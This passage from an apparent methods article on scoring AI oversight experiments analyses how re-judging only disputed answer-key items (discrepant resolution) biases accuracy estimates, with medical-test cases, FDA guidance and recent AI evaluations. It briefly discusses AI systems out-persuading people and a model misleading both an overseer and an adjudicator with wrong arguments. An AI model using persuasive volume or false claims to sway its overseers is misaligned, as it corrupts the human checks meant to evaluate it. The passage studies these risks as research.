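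What appellants know also affects which labels they challenge. TREC told each team how likely each document had been to enter the sample, so a team could concentrate on the labels that would change its score most. This uses an adjudicator's time efficiently if the aim is to correct the scores, but it makes the successful appeals a poor guide to how often the key is wrong overall.

The choice of adjudicator was easier for TREC than it would be in medicine or physics. The Topic Authority defined relevance, as the lead lawyer would in a real case, so a ruling could be inconsistent or careless but could hardly rest on a false theory of relevance. A diagnosis, by contrast, is right or wrong whatever the adjudicator thinks, so an expert who hears appeals about diagnoses may share the key writer's mistake. An expert who hears only the appellant's argument may also be wrongly persuaded by it. TREC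 at least gave the appeals to someone who had not written the disputed labels. Grossman's second look suggests that close cases need more than one ruling.

Finally, the organizers have to decide whose score changes when an appeal succeeds. TREC corrected the label for every team. The Educational Testing Service raised 250,000 scores after one student challenged the pyramid question. Giving credit only to the appellant would be a mistake in an oversight experiment, because two overseers could give the same answer and receive different scores, and the protocol whose overseers complained more would have an advantage. Correcting the key for everyone avoids that problem, although which items get corrected still depends on who appealed.

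## What does re-judging only the disputed answers do to the scores?

The TREC organizers corrected individual labels only when a team appealed, and teams rarely had a reason to appeal a label they agreed with. Any review that starts from disagreements has the same gap. An adjudicator re-judges the discordant items, on which the overseer and the key gave different answers, and the experimenters then correct the key and recompute the score. Medical statisticians call this discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. The recomputed score can be further from the truth than the original one, even if the adjudicator never makes a mistake and every correction makes the key more accurate.

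### Tests that outperformed their reference

Medical researchers met this problem when they evaluated new tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection. Their reference was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) explains that specialists agreed culture almost never gives a positive result for an uninfected person but misses some infections. Newer tests such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect, could find infections that culture had missed. When they did, researchers using culture as the answer key counted the correct result as a false positive.

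Retesting every specimen would have been expensive, because most are negative on both tests. Researchers therefore used a third test, the resolver, only on specimens where the first two disagreed. Some retested only one of the two kinds of disagreement. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that published estimates for two DNA tests came from studies that had retested only specimens that were positive on the DNA test and negative on culture.

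Alonzo and Pepe use a 1991 study of 324 patients at two clinics in China and Taiwan to show what such a review can miss. The study compared culture with a new test, an immunoassay that detects the bacterium's proteins. The two tests agreed on 20 positive and 294 negative specimens. Seven others were positive only on the immunoassay, and three only on culture. The immunoassay therefore detected 20 of the 23 infections that culture found, a sensitivity (the share of infected people that a test detects) of 87.0%.

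Among the ten disputed specimens, PCR confirmed infection in four of the seven that were positive only by immunoassay and two of the three that were positive only by culture. After this revision, the immunoassay had found 24 of 26 infections, a sensitivity of 92.3%.

But the researchers had also run PCR on the undisputed specimens, and it was positive on two of the 294 that the immunoassay and culture had both called negative. Alonzo and Pepe counted a patient as infected if either culture or PCR was positive, whatever the immunoassay result. That makes 29 infections, of which the immunoassay found 24, or 82.8%. Resolving the disagreements had raised the estimate by five points, while the fuller check lowered it by four. (Their rule also counts as infected the patient whose culture result PCR had contradicted. Adding only the two missed infections gives 24 out of 28, or 85.7%.)

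Two specimens matter this much because so few patients were infected. If PCR had been positive on nine of the 294, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%. The estimate depends heavily on specimens that discrepant resolution does not retest.

### Hadgu's objection and the reply

According to Alonzo and Pepe, researchers had used discrepant resolution since at least 1984 before anyone published an objection. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, published in The Lancet, Hadgu (1996) argued that the method overestimates a new test's accuracy even when a perfect test resolves the disagreements. Only specimens on which the new test and culture disagree are retested. If both miss an infection, nobody retests the specimen, and the new test's negative result is counted as correct.

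In a 1998 reply, Green, Black and Johnson compared the errors from using culture alone with those from discrepant resolution, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. They concluded that discrepant resolution has little effect on specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, and that its estimates of specificity are usually less biased than those from culture alone.

The data from China and Taiwan suggest that both sides had a point. The immunoassay's specificity was 97.7% against culture and 99.0% after the disagreements were resolved, and Alonzo and Pepe's fuller check also gave 99.0%. Nearly 300 of the patients were classed as uninfected, so a few hidden infections among them barely change the specificity. They change the sensitivity a good deal, because it is based on fewer than 30 patients. The defense is therefore much stronger for specificity than for sensitivity.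 Green and colleagues also found that an imperfect resolver can make the bias larger, and Alonzo and Pepe were particularly worried about this when the resolver tends to make the same mistakes as the new test.

Hadgu (2001) disagreed in *Discrepant analysis*, using an example from the published literature to argue that the overestimates could be clinically important. Hadgu also objected on principle that a new test should have no part in determining who has the disease. In discrepant resolution it does have a part, because culture results are rechecked only when they differ from the new test's results. This is a form of incorporation bias, in which the judgment being tested helps determine the standard it is tested against.

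The principle is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show that leaving the reference uncorrected is any better. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, found that the revised estimates of sensitivity and specificity are never lower than the original ones, but that either the revised or the original estimate can be closer to the truth. The reference can miss an infection or report one that isn't there, and the new test can agree or disagree with it each time. These errors push the estimate in different directions and sometimes cancel out, so correcting only some of them can spoil an estimate that was right by accident. But the uncorrected estimate can also be very wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity is 98% but would appear to be 67.1%.

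### The FDA's 220 patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale, took Hadgu's side. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an older, imperfect one give these results:

| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the condition | Do not have it |
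|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Suppose a perfect resolver retests the other nine and matches the new test on eight and the older test on one. If the researchers then change the older test's results to match the resolver's, the new test agrees with the revised results on 219 patients, or 99.5%.

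The new test is actually right about only 212 patients, or 96.4%. Both tests were wrong about the other seven, missing the condition in six patients and flagging one healthy patient. The original figure of 95.9% was only half a point too low because the seven shared mistakes marked as correct offset most of the eight correct dissents marked as wrong. The revision corrected the dissents but still counts the shared mistakes as correct, so the new figure is about three points too high.

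The effect on sensitivity is larger. In the revised results, the new test finds 45 of 46 patients with the condition, or 97.8%. It actually finds 44 of 51, or 86.3%. A doctor relying on the revised figure would expect the test to miss one in 46 patients with the condition, but it misses about one in seven.

The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" and advises manufacturers to report the original table. But it accepts one conclusion from a retest with a perfect resolver, that the new test is right more often than the older one. When the two tests agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the nine disagreements, and the new test was right in eight of them. Similarly, a perfect adjudicator who reviews only the disagreements between an overseer and an answer key can tell which is more accurate.

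The retest shows that the new test is right about seven more patients than the older one, but not how accurate either test is. The number of correct results could be 212 against 205, as it is here, or 150 against 143 if the two tests shared many more mistakes.

Some medical researchers still use the practice, although *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review from 2019, reports that experts typically advise against it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, from 2022, reports 100% sensitivity for a chlamydia test on urine samples "after discrepant resolution". This means only that no disputed sample turned out to be an infection that the test had missed. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, from 2023, follows the FDA's approach. Its researchers retested disputed specimens to find out what had gone wrong and reported the findings, but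 left the scores unchanged.

### Why a coin flip would also raise the score

An adjudicator who reviews only disagreements can turn them into agreements but can't turn any agreement into a disagreement. The score can therefore only stay the same or rise, however bad the adjudicator is.

The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. In its example, a coin would on average turn half of the nine disagreements into agreements, raising the figure from 95.9% to about 98% without adding any information about the patients.

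Re-judging disputed answers by coin flip would, on average, move an overseer's score halfway to 100%. Someone who guesses on every two-option question would go from 50% to 75%. In the running example, with 8% of items miskeyed, A's score would rise from 84.4% to 92.2% and B's from 89.3% to 94.7%. A perfect adjudicator would raise both scores by less, because only 41% of A's dissents and 22% of B's are correct, while a coin upholds half on average.

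Evidence that the key was bad or that the adjudicator was competent therefore has to come from the rulings themselves, not from a higher score after a review.

### When each overseer appeals only their own errors

Suppose that each item has two options and that a perfect adjudicator reviews every item on which one overseer disagreed with the key, and no others. On soundly keyed items the adjudicator upholds the key, so the overseer still earns (1 − e)s. On miskeyed items, the overseer now gets credit for correct dissents, which adds er. The shared mistakes never reach the adjudicator, so the overseer keeps the credit for those too, which is e(1 − r). Therefore:

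revised score = (1 − e)s + er + e(1 − r) = (1 − e)s + e

The score no longer depends on r, the overseer's accuracy on miskeyed items. The overseer now gets a point for every miskeyed item, whether it answers correctly or makes the same mistake as the key. An overseer who catches every mistake in the key therefore gets the same score as one who catches none, provided they do equally well on the correctly keyed items.

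Protocol A's score rises to 90.8% and B's to 91.7%. The ranking is still wrong, even though the adjudicator made no mistakes. B's remaining lead comes entirely from its small advantage on the sound items, because the miskeyed items no longer affect the gap. When A gets a miskeyed item right and B gets it wrong, both receive the point for opposite answers.

This kind of review does correct some rankings. If the better protocol leads on the sound items and fell behind only because its overseer correctly disagreed with the key more often, the revised scores will rank it first. They will not do so when its advantage comes from the miskeyed items, as A's does.

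Hawkins and colleagues found that the revision could move a score closer to the truth or further from it, and the formula also shows when each happens. The revised score is too high by e(1 − r), the share of the test made up of shared mistakes. The original score is off by e(2r − 1), too low when r is above 50% and too high when r is below it. The revised score is therefore closer only if r is above two-thirds. A, with an r of 80%, goes from 4.8 points too low to 1.6 points too high. B, with an r of 30%, goes from 3.2 points too high to 5.6 points too high. At an r of 50%, the original score is exactly right, and reviewing the dissents makes it too high.

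Revised scores are still useful because, with a perfect adjudicator, an overseer's true accuracy cannot be higher than the revised score. A protocol that still scores badly after the review is therefore bad. The review also makes a large lead more trustworthy. The original lead can differ from the true lead by up to 2e, but the revised lead can differ from it by at most e, because only the difference in r remains uncorrected. If 3% of items are miskeyed, a revised lead of more than three points shows that the leading protocol is better on those questions, while an original lead would have to exceed six points to show this.

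In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, for example, the judges may have been right to disagree with the answer key in four cases. Counting all four as correct puts debate 11.4 points ahead of consultancy. If the judges were not right to disagree in any other case, and 3% of the key's answers were wrong, the true lead would be within three points of 11.4, ignoring chance.

With three or more options, an overseer can also answer a miskeyed item wrongly without matching the key. The adjudicator leaves that answer marked as an error, so r no longer drops out of the revised score. The score is then (1 − e)s + e(r + q), where q is again the share of miskeyed items on which the overseer gives the keyed answer. It is still too high by eq, the credit for mistakes the overseer shares with the key.

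### When the corrected key applies to both

Experimenters can avoid crediting opposite answers to the same item by correcting the key once and rescoring every overseer against it, as TREC did. The scores then depend on who was allowed to appeal. The table continues the running example of 1,000 items, 80 of them miskeyed. Its figures are calculated assuming that both overseers answer every item, that anyone allowed to appeal does so whenever they disagree with the key, and that the adjudicator is always right. B is also assumed to have a 30% chance of being right on a miskeyed item whether or not A is right.

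| Who may appeal | Miskeyed items corrected (out of 80) | Protocol A | Protocol B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 84.4% | 89.3% | B by 4.9 points |
| Each, for their own score only | 64 for A, 24 for B | 90.8% | 91.7% | B by 0.9 |
| Only A, new key for both | 64 | 90.8% | 86.8% | A by 4.0 |
| Only B, new key for both | 24 | 85.8% | 91.7% | B by 5.9 |
| Both, new key for both | About 69 | 90.3% | 87.2% | A by 3.1 |
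| True accuracy | All 80 | 89.2% | 86.1% | A by 3.1 |

If only A may appeal, A ends up ahead of B, but by too much, because the adjudicator never sees the items on which A repeated the key's mistake and B caught it. On each of these roughly five items, A keeps a point that should have gone to B.

If only B may appeal, the adjudicator corrects 24 items and the share of miskeyed items falls from 8% to 5.6%. This improves the key but makes the ranking worse, because B's false lead grows from 4.9 points to 5.9. B gains a mark on each of the 24 corrected items, while A gains a mark on the 19 or so that it also got right and loses one on each of the other five. The 45 items on which A was right and B repeated the key's mistake stay miskeyed, because B has no reason to appeal them.

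If both overseers may appeal, A leads by the correct 3.1 points. Any item they answer the same way adds the same amount to both scores, even if the key is wrong, so it cannot affect the lead. If their answers differ, at least one must disagree with the key, so the adjudicator reviews the item and rules correctly. On the remaining 11 or so miskeyed items, both overseers gave the key's wrong answer, which makes both scores 1.1 points too high but does not change the lead.

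That argument works for any number of options and doesn't assume independence, but the other figures do. Depending on how much the overseers' successes on miskeyed items overlap, A's lead could be 3.1 to 6.3 points when only A may appeal, and B's lead could be 4.9 to 8.1 points when only B may appeal. When both may appeal, the two scores could be up to 1.6 points too high. So whatever the overlap, the ranking is wrong when only B may appeal and right when both may.

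Cheng and colleagues relied on a similar cancellation in their chlamydia study of 1,138 men. They estimated relative sensitivity, one test's sensitivity divided by another's, because relative measures are less prone to bias when researchers have confirmed only some of the results. Infections that both tests miss lower both sensitivities in the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio.

Several ordinary features of an experiment can undo the cancellation. Appellants may differ in how many of their disagreements they pursue, as the TREC teams did, and a protocol whose overseers seldom appeal is then scored almost as if it had no right of appeal. The comparison of GPT-4 with DeBERTa-v3 by Nahum and colleagues was also partly one-sided, because DeBERTa-v3 was not among the models whose disagreements they re-judged. If it caught label mistakes that those models repeated, the revised labels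 still count its correct answers as errors, and GPT-4's lead is somewhat too large.

Experimenters also often divide the questions between the protocols, so that no overseer sees the same story or problem twice. If each item is judged under only one protocol, no overseer from the other side can dispute a shared mistake. Even if both sides have a full right of appeal, their expected scores are then those in the table's second row, where B wins by 0.9 points. To benefit from shared appeals, the experimenters need an answer to every item under both protocols, though the two answers can come from different people.

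The cancellation also fails for scores that reward confidence. Suppose the key is wrong on an item and both judges agree with it, one with 95% confidence and the other with 60%. Nobody appeals, because neither judge was marked wrong. Under the logarithmic score described earlier, the more confident judge scores about 0.7 higher on that item, but would score 3 lower if the key were corrected. To keep the comparison accurate, the adjudicator would have to review every item on which the judges' probabilities differ, which is usually nearly all of them.

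### What recent AI evaluations re-judged

Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026), in *TalkTag*, used discrepant resolution to evaluate a language model that marks grammatical errors, such as "goed" for "went", in transcripts of children's stories. They first compared the model's markings with a manual reference. Because the reference might have omissions, a reviewer then judged the 44 cases where the two differed, without knowing which version came from the model. On the utterances that contained errors, exact matches rose from 66.7% to 82.8%.

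Hiding the source was sensible, and the review gave the researchers a much better idea of which apparent errors were real. Nearly half of the model's apparent failures on those utterances were acceptable. But the review covered only disagreements, so it could not lower the score. The model and the reference quite likely missed some of the same errors, because the researchers trained the model partly on manually reviewed utterances from the same collection. If the people who prepared the reference tended to overlook some kind of error, the model probably learned to overlook it too.

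Venturini and colleagues call the revised figure conservative. They may have been conservative about doubtful cases, but they weren't about the matches, because they accepted all of them. If a reviewer had found a shared mistake in one in twenty of the original matches, the revised figure would have been just under 80%. They also had people review the model's markings on new material from the same collection, but that separate check doesn't correct this score.

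Errors reported by the system under test can also be added to the key. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) examines ways to build a key for detecting factual errors in medical text. When the researchers used only the sections on which all their annotators agreed, six sections counted as containing an error, and a language model acting as judge had a precision of 2%. A key with so few errors is poorly suited to scoring a judge that reports many. In the other versions, medical experts or fact-checkers also reviewed errors that only one annotator or only the model had reported, and could add them to the key.

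When only the disputed answers are re-judged, the model can be marked right even if all the annotators were wrong, which a fixed key would not allow. The model's reports also influence the standard used to score it. No one reports an error that the model and all the annotators missed, so an estimate of the share of errors the model catches will tend to be too high.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an AI system that answers questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers sent a question to adjudication when two human annotators disagreed or when either gave no answer. The AI system's answers did not affect that decision, so the procedure satisfies Hadgu's principle. But when both annotators gave the same answer, the researchers used it without further review, so the system would lose a point for a correct answer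 if both annotators had made the same mistake.

Annotators can agree on many wrong labels. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labeled 1,000 Arabic social-media posts about anxiety and agreed on 511 of them. One researcher then reviewed every post against the written guidelines, and a second checked the proposed labels. They changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels, or 23.5%. Reviewing only the 489 disagreements would have left those 120 labels unchanged.

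That rate may not carry over to an oversight experiment. The labels depended on detailed guidelines that both annotators could misapply in the same way, and many of the agreed posts were in a catch-all category. The second researcher also saw the first one's proposals, so the two reviewers were not independent. Even a much lower rate would matter because agreements usually far outnumber disagreements. If an overseer agrees with the key on 90% of items and 2% of those agreements are shared mistakes, the overseer's score is inflated by 1.8 percentage points, which reviewing only the disagreements cannot correct.

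## Can the adjudicator judge the dispute fairly?

The arithmetic in the last section assumed that the adjudicator makes no mistakes. Real adjudicators sometimes uphold a wrong key and sometimes give in to an overseer who is wrong. What they see before ruling affects which mistake they are more likely to make.

### How the overseer's judgment gets into the key

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) illustrates incorporation bias, the problem behind Hadgu's objection, with a study of scans for detecting faulty shunts. Shunts are tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain, and the researchers counted one as faulty if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it. But the surgeons had seen the scans before deciding, so a misleading scan could lead to an operation that then counted as proof that the scan was right.

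An adjudicator's revisions to an answer key can favor the overseer in three ways. First, if an item is reviewed only because the overseer disagreed with the key, even a perfect adjudicator will leave in place the mistakes that the overseer and the key share. Second, the adjudicator may see the overseer's answer or read the argument for it. Third, the adjudicator may consult the AI model that advised the overseer. If that model wrongly convinced the overseer that two drugs are safe to combine, and the adjudicator asks it too, the same mistake can produce both the overseer's disagreement and the ruling that upholds it.

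Hiding the overseer's answer stops it from swaying the adjudicator, but the same items still come up for review, and a model can still mislead both people.

### What the adjudicator's mistakes do to the score

Suppose again that each item has two options and that an appeal changes only the appellant's own score. Let b be the chance that the adjudicator accepts a wrong dissent, and c the chance that the adjudicator rejects a correct one. Then:

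revised score = (1 − e)s + e + (1 − e)(1 − s)b − erc

The first two terms are the score a perfect adjudicator would produce. The third is the credit the overseer gains for wrong dissents that the adjudicator accepts, and the fourth is the credit it loses for correct dissents that the adjudicator rejects.

In the running example, protocol A's overseer wrongly disagrees with the key on 92 of 1,000 items and correctly disagrees on 64. If b is 20%, accepted mistakes add 1.8 points to A's score. If c is 50%, rejected corrections subtract 3.2 points. The table uses invented error rates to show how different adjudicators affect both protocols. Leads are calculated before rounding.

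| Adjudicator | b | c | Protocol A | Protocol B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always upholds the key | 0% | 100% | 84.4% | 89.3% | B by 4.9 points |
| Leans toward the key | 5% | 70% | 86.8% | 90.5% | B by 3.7 |
| Makes both mistakes fairly often | 20% | 50% | 89.4% | 92.2% | B by 2.7 |
| Is never wrong | 0% | 0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | B by 0.9 |
| Leans toward the overseer | 60% | 20% | 95.0% | 96.2% | B by 1.2 |
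| Always accepts the dissent | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | None |
| *True accuracy* | | | 89.2% | 86.1% | A by 3.1 |

The adjudicator in the third row brings A's score closer to the truth than a perfect adjudicator does, but only because rejected corrections happen to offset most of the credit for shared mistakes. B's score gets worse. On B's dissents, this adjudicator makes about 12 good changes to the key and 17 bad ones, so the revised key has more errors than the original.

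Correcting one key for both protocols, with both allowed to appeal, gave the right lead when the adjudicator was perfect. With an imperfect adjudicator, the lead becomes:

measured lead = (1 − 2b)(1 − e)Δs + (1 − 2c)eΔr

A wrong ruling on an item that the overseers answered differently counts double, because it takes a point from the overseer who was right and gives it to the other. If c is 50%, the last term is zero, which removes A's large advantage on the miskeyed items and leaves B ahead by about half a point. If b is 20%, A stays ahead only while c is below about 43%.

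This formula also assumes that the adjudicator treats dissents from both sides alike. Suppose B's overseers write more persuasive appeals, so the adjudicator accepts half of their wrong dissents but only a fifth of A's. If the two overseers err independently on the sound items, this gives B an advantage of about 4.5 points, which is more than A's true lead. Comparing the protocols can therefore end up measuring how well each one equips people to argue.

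### Seeing the key before ruling

An adjudicator who knows which answer is the key's, or has read its author's explanation, is likely to err in the other direction, by favoring the key. The explanation comes from an expert and usually makes sense, as GPQA's validators found when they withdrew answers after reading one. The adjudicator therefore accepts fewer bad dissents but also rejects more correct ones, which raises c. The overseer with the most correct dissents loses the most from this. In the second row of the table, A loses 4.5 points to rejected corrections and B loses only 1.7.

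### How persuasive can a wrong argument be?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how well AI systems persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could earn cash bonuses. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

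Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

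These figures don't give a value for b. The participants were online volunteers discussing policy, not experts deciding a factual dispute with time to look things up, and the researchers measured a shift in opinion instead of a verdict. Knowledge helped a little, as the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a fair amount about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

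An overseer who works with a model can easily attach dozens of claims to an appeal, and the number may impress a busy adjudicator. A word limit would probably reduce that advantage, but it would also hurt an overseer whose correct argument needs a long explanation.

### When the adjudicator uses the same AI

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how much the apparent benefit of AI assistance depends on who or what sets the correct answers. Its AI judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos, first alone and then with the AI's scores and reasons. A researcher settled the correct scores after reviewing the blind ratings, the raters' discussion and the AI's commentary.

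Because the commentary could have influenced the researcher, Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other definitions of the correct score, all calculated from the blind ratings. The table gives the raters' average distance from the correct score on the 86 ratings for which they saw the AI's unaltered output.

| How the correct score was set | Error alone | Error with AI | Improvement |
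|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who saw the AI's commentary | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Mean of blind ratings, rounded | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Most common rating | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The AI appears to help under every rule for setting the correct score, but the improvement is 30% to 65% smaller when the AI has no part in setting it. These smaller figures are also biased, because the blind ratings help set the standard they are measured against. The true benefit could be larger or smaller. Part of the improvement could also come from practice, since nobody rated the videos a second time without the AI.

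A second comparison, between two versions of the judge, is harder to explain away. Dong and colleagues ran the judge on Google's Gemini and also tried it with a GPT model. The two versions were about equally accurate against the blind consensus, with average errors of 0.85 and 0.87. Against the researcher's scores, however, the Gemini version's error was 0.55 and the GPT version's was 1.00. This gap would be expected if the Gemini version's commentary had drawn the researcher toward its scores, though the researcher still gave a different score on 47% of the items. Another possible explanation is that Gemini noticed real faults that both the raters and the GPT version missed, since the GPT version saw only sampled frames of each video.

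Less expert reviewers may be easier to sway. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators in which crowd workers saw a model's suggested labels on subjective labeling tasks. The workers' labels moved toward the suggestions. Scoring models against these assisted labels, rather than labels from unassisted workers, raised F1 by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

Two models can also share mistakes without any contact, because they learned from the same data. *False Confidence* (2026) tested whether a model outlined neck bones equally well for different groups of patients. The researchers scored its outlines on 76 scans against experts' outlines, and again against those of a second model trained partly on the same expert labels. The difference between groups was not significant when they used the experts' outlines (p = 0.27), but it was when they used the second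 model's (p = 0.026). The two models' outlines were so similar that most of the ordinary variation in the scores disappeared, which made a small difference look reliable.

Agreement between two AI adjudicators is therefore hard to interpret. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) used one model to decide whether problems reported by AI code reviewers were real, and a second model to recheck 40 of those decisions. The two models agreed on all 40. Two adjudicators who each made independent mistakes 10% of the time would agree on all 40 less than once in 2,000 attempts, so either both models were very accurate or they made the same mistakes. Kwon acknowledges that the check can't rule out shared errors. The first model had also accepted at least 32 of the 40 reports, so the sample contained little evidence about whether it wrongly rejected real problems.

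Kwon learned more by testing the first model on reports with known answers. It rejected all 12 reports that Kwon had changed from true to false and accepted 11 of 12 unaltered true ones. With only 12 altered reports in the test, the model could still miss up to about a quarter of such false reports.

### When everyone looks at the same evidence

An adjudicator who has never seen the overseer's answer and uses no AI can still repeat the overseer's mistake by relying on the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for disease around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the answer key was a person's reading of the same image the AI had examined, and in one other study its source was unclear.

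Dentists can miss much of the disease on these X-rays. In a study of human cadavers that used tissue samples as the standard, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the diseased roots, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that an AI that only reproduced such X-ray readings could be reported to find 90% of the disease while actually finding about 26%. They present this as a scenario, since a real system might see signs that dentists overlook. In one study, a family of commercial products found 92.3% of the disease when judged against people's readings of the same X-rays. In another, it found 47.9% when judged against three-dimensional scans read by specialists who hadn't seen the AI's results. The two studies used different patients and designs, so the choice of standard may explain only part of that gap.

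Alkhattab and Bokhary found no study in which the AI's output had influenced the human labels, so this was not strictly incorporation bias. Blinding the readers would not have helped, because neither the AI nor the dentist can see a lesion that doesn't show up on the X-ray. An adjudicator in that position needs evidence the overseer lacked, or at least did not rely on.

### Should the adjudicator hear the argument?

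Doctors who plan diagnostic studies have long faced this choice. No single test reliably shows how far Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, has spread. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a trial comparing two kinds of scan, therefore planned to have a panel of experts decide. A panel that saw the scans being tested might trust them too much and make them look more accurate than they were, but without them it might misdiagnose some patients.

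In one case from the experiment by Dong and colleagues, a blind adjudicator would clearly have been wrong. The narrator of a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, says that DNA is copied during the stage called prophase I. It is actually copied before the division starts. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when working alone, but the AI judge caught the mistake. Any key built from the blind ratings would therefore have marked the AI wrong. The researcher who read the AI's commentary could confirm the point in a biology textbook.

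Blind experts may also fail to reach a clear answer. In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from an imperfect AI classifier. The help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against labels from the public database that had also supplied the classifier's training labels. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who saw neither those labels nor the AI's output, could not classify 23 of the images as healthy or arthritic. On the other 27, the students improved only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

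Most of that change came from leaving out the 23 unclear images, where the classifier's help had moved the students furthest toward the database's labels. But the panel also reversed the labels on five images, including three where the classifier had disagreed with the database. Students who agreed with the classifier on those three had counted as relying on it too much under the database's labels, but counted as relying on it correctly under the panel's. Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was right, since its members often disagreed before discussing the cases.

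Choosing an adjudicator is harder when the overseer knows more than any available expert. Suppose the key is wrong on 8% of items, and the overseer is right on 98% of the correctly keyed items and 95% of the miskeyed ones. On 1,000 items, this overseer correctly disagrees with the key 76 times and wrongly 18 times. An adjudicator who accepts 20% of wrong dissents and rejects 50% of correct ones would settle about 53 of these 94 disputes correctly. The overseer's revised score would be 94.7%, three points below its true accuracy.

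An adjudicator that always sided with the overseer would be right in 76 of the 94 disputes, but it would be useless for measuring overseers because every overseer would score 100%. An adjudicator has to be able to rule against a bad overseer without relying on a good one's judgment.

### A blind judgment followed by an informed one

As a compromise, the adjudicator could answer the question alone, record that answer, and then read the arguments and rule again. The METRIC researchers considered something similar and decided it would take too much staff time in a large trial. An experiment that needs rulings on only a few dozen disputed items might have enough staff time. In the pilot study *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, researchers tried a three-step procedure for panel diagnosis on 11 cases of memory and thinking disorders and judged it feasible.

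By recording the adjudicator's first answer, the experimenters can count how many rulings changed after the adjudicator read the arguments. They would still have to examine each change to tell whether the adjudicator learned something or fell for a bad argument.

A first answer may also be hard to shift. Dong and colleagues secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, warning the raters only that the AI could make mistakes. The raters clearly disagreed with just 44% of these planted errors, but they changed their own scores on only 21%. About a sixth of those changes moved toward the planted score. The raters also changed their scores on 17% of the items where the AI's score was about right. Many of their scores on those items needed no correction, so this doesn't show that they ignored good advice. But a person who holds on to a first answer will probably accept fewer wrong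 dissents and reject more correct ones.

When the overseer is more capable than the adjudicator, the adjudicator will often repeat the key's mistake in the blind stage. The informed stage can correct it if the right answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, as in the meiosis example. It helps much less if the adjudicator would need years of training to follow the argument.

### Arguments from both sides

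An adjudicator who hears only the appellant may miss a good counterargument. Having someone argue for the key should make a wrong dissent easier to reject without hiding the reasons for a correct one. In one of the studies by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, showing people arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong.

Using a debate to settle the dispute becomes circular if debate is one of the protocols under test. Suppose an overseer disagreed with the key because a debater invented a convincing but false objection. An adjudicator who hears the same two arguments may well make the same mistake, and the experimenters would then record it as a success for debate. If the other protocol is consultancy, its overseers lose credit whenever they resist an argument that persuades debate judges.

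Repeating the debate in front of new people can remove careless mistakes, much as pooling several judges' verdicts raised agreement with the key in Khan and colleagues' study. It can't remove the errors that debate tends to produce in everyone, which matter most when deciding whether to use debate. Two-sided argument is a better way to settle disputes when the experiment tests a different protocol, provided that the adjudicator can check the decisive claims. If the overseer is above expert level, someone equally capable must also argue for the key, and that may have to be another copy of the same model.

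### Proofs and programs

Some disputes can be settled without an expert who understands the subject as well as the overseer. In mathematics, for example, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof against fixed rules. If the program accepts an overseer's proof, it doesn't matter how difficult the proof is or how persuasive its author is.

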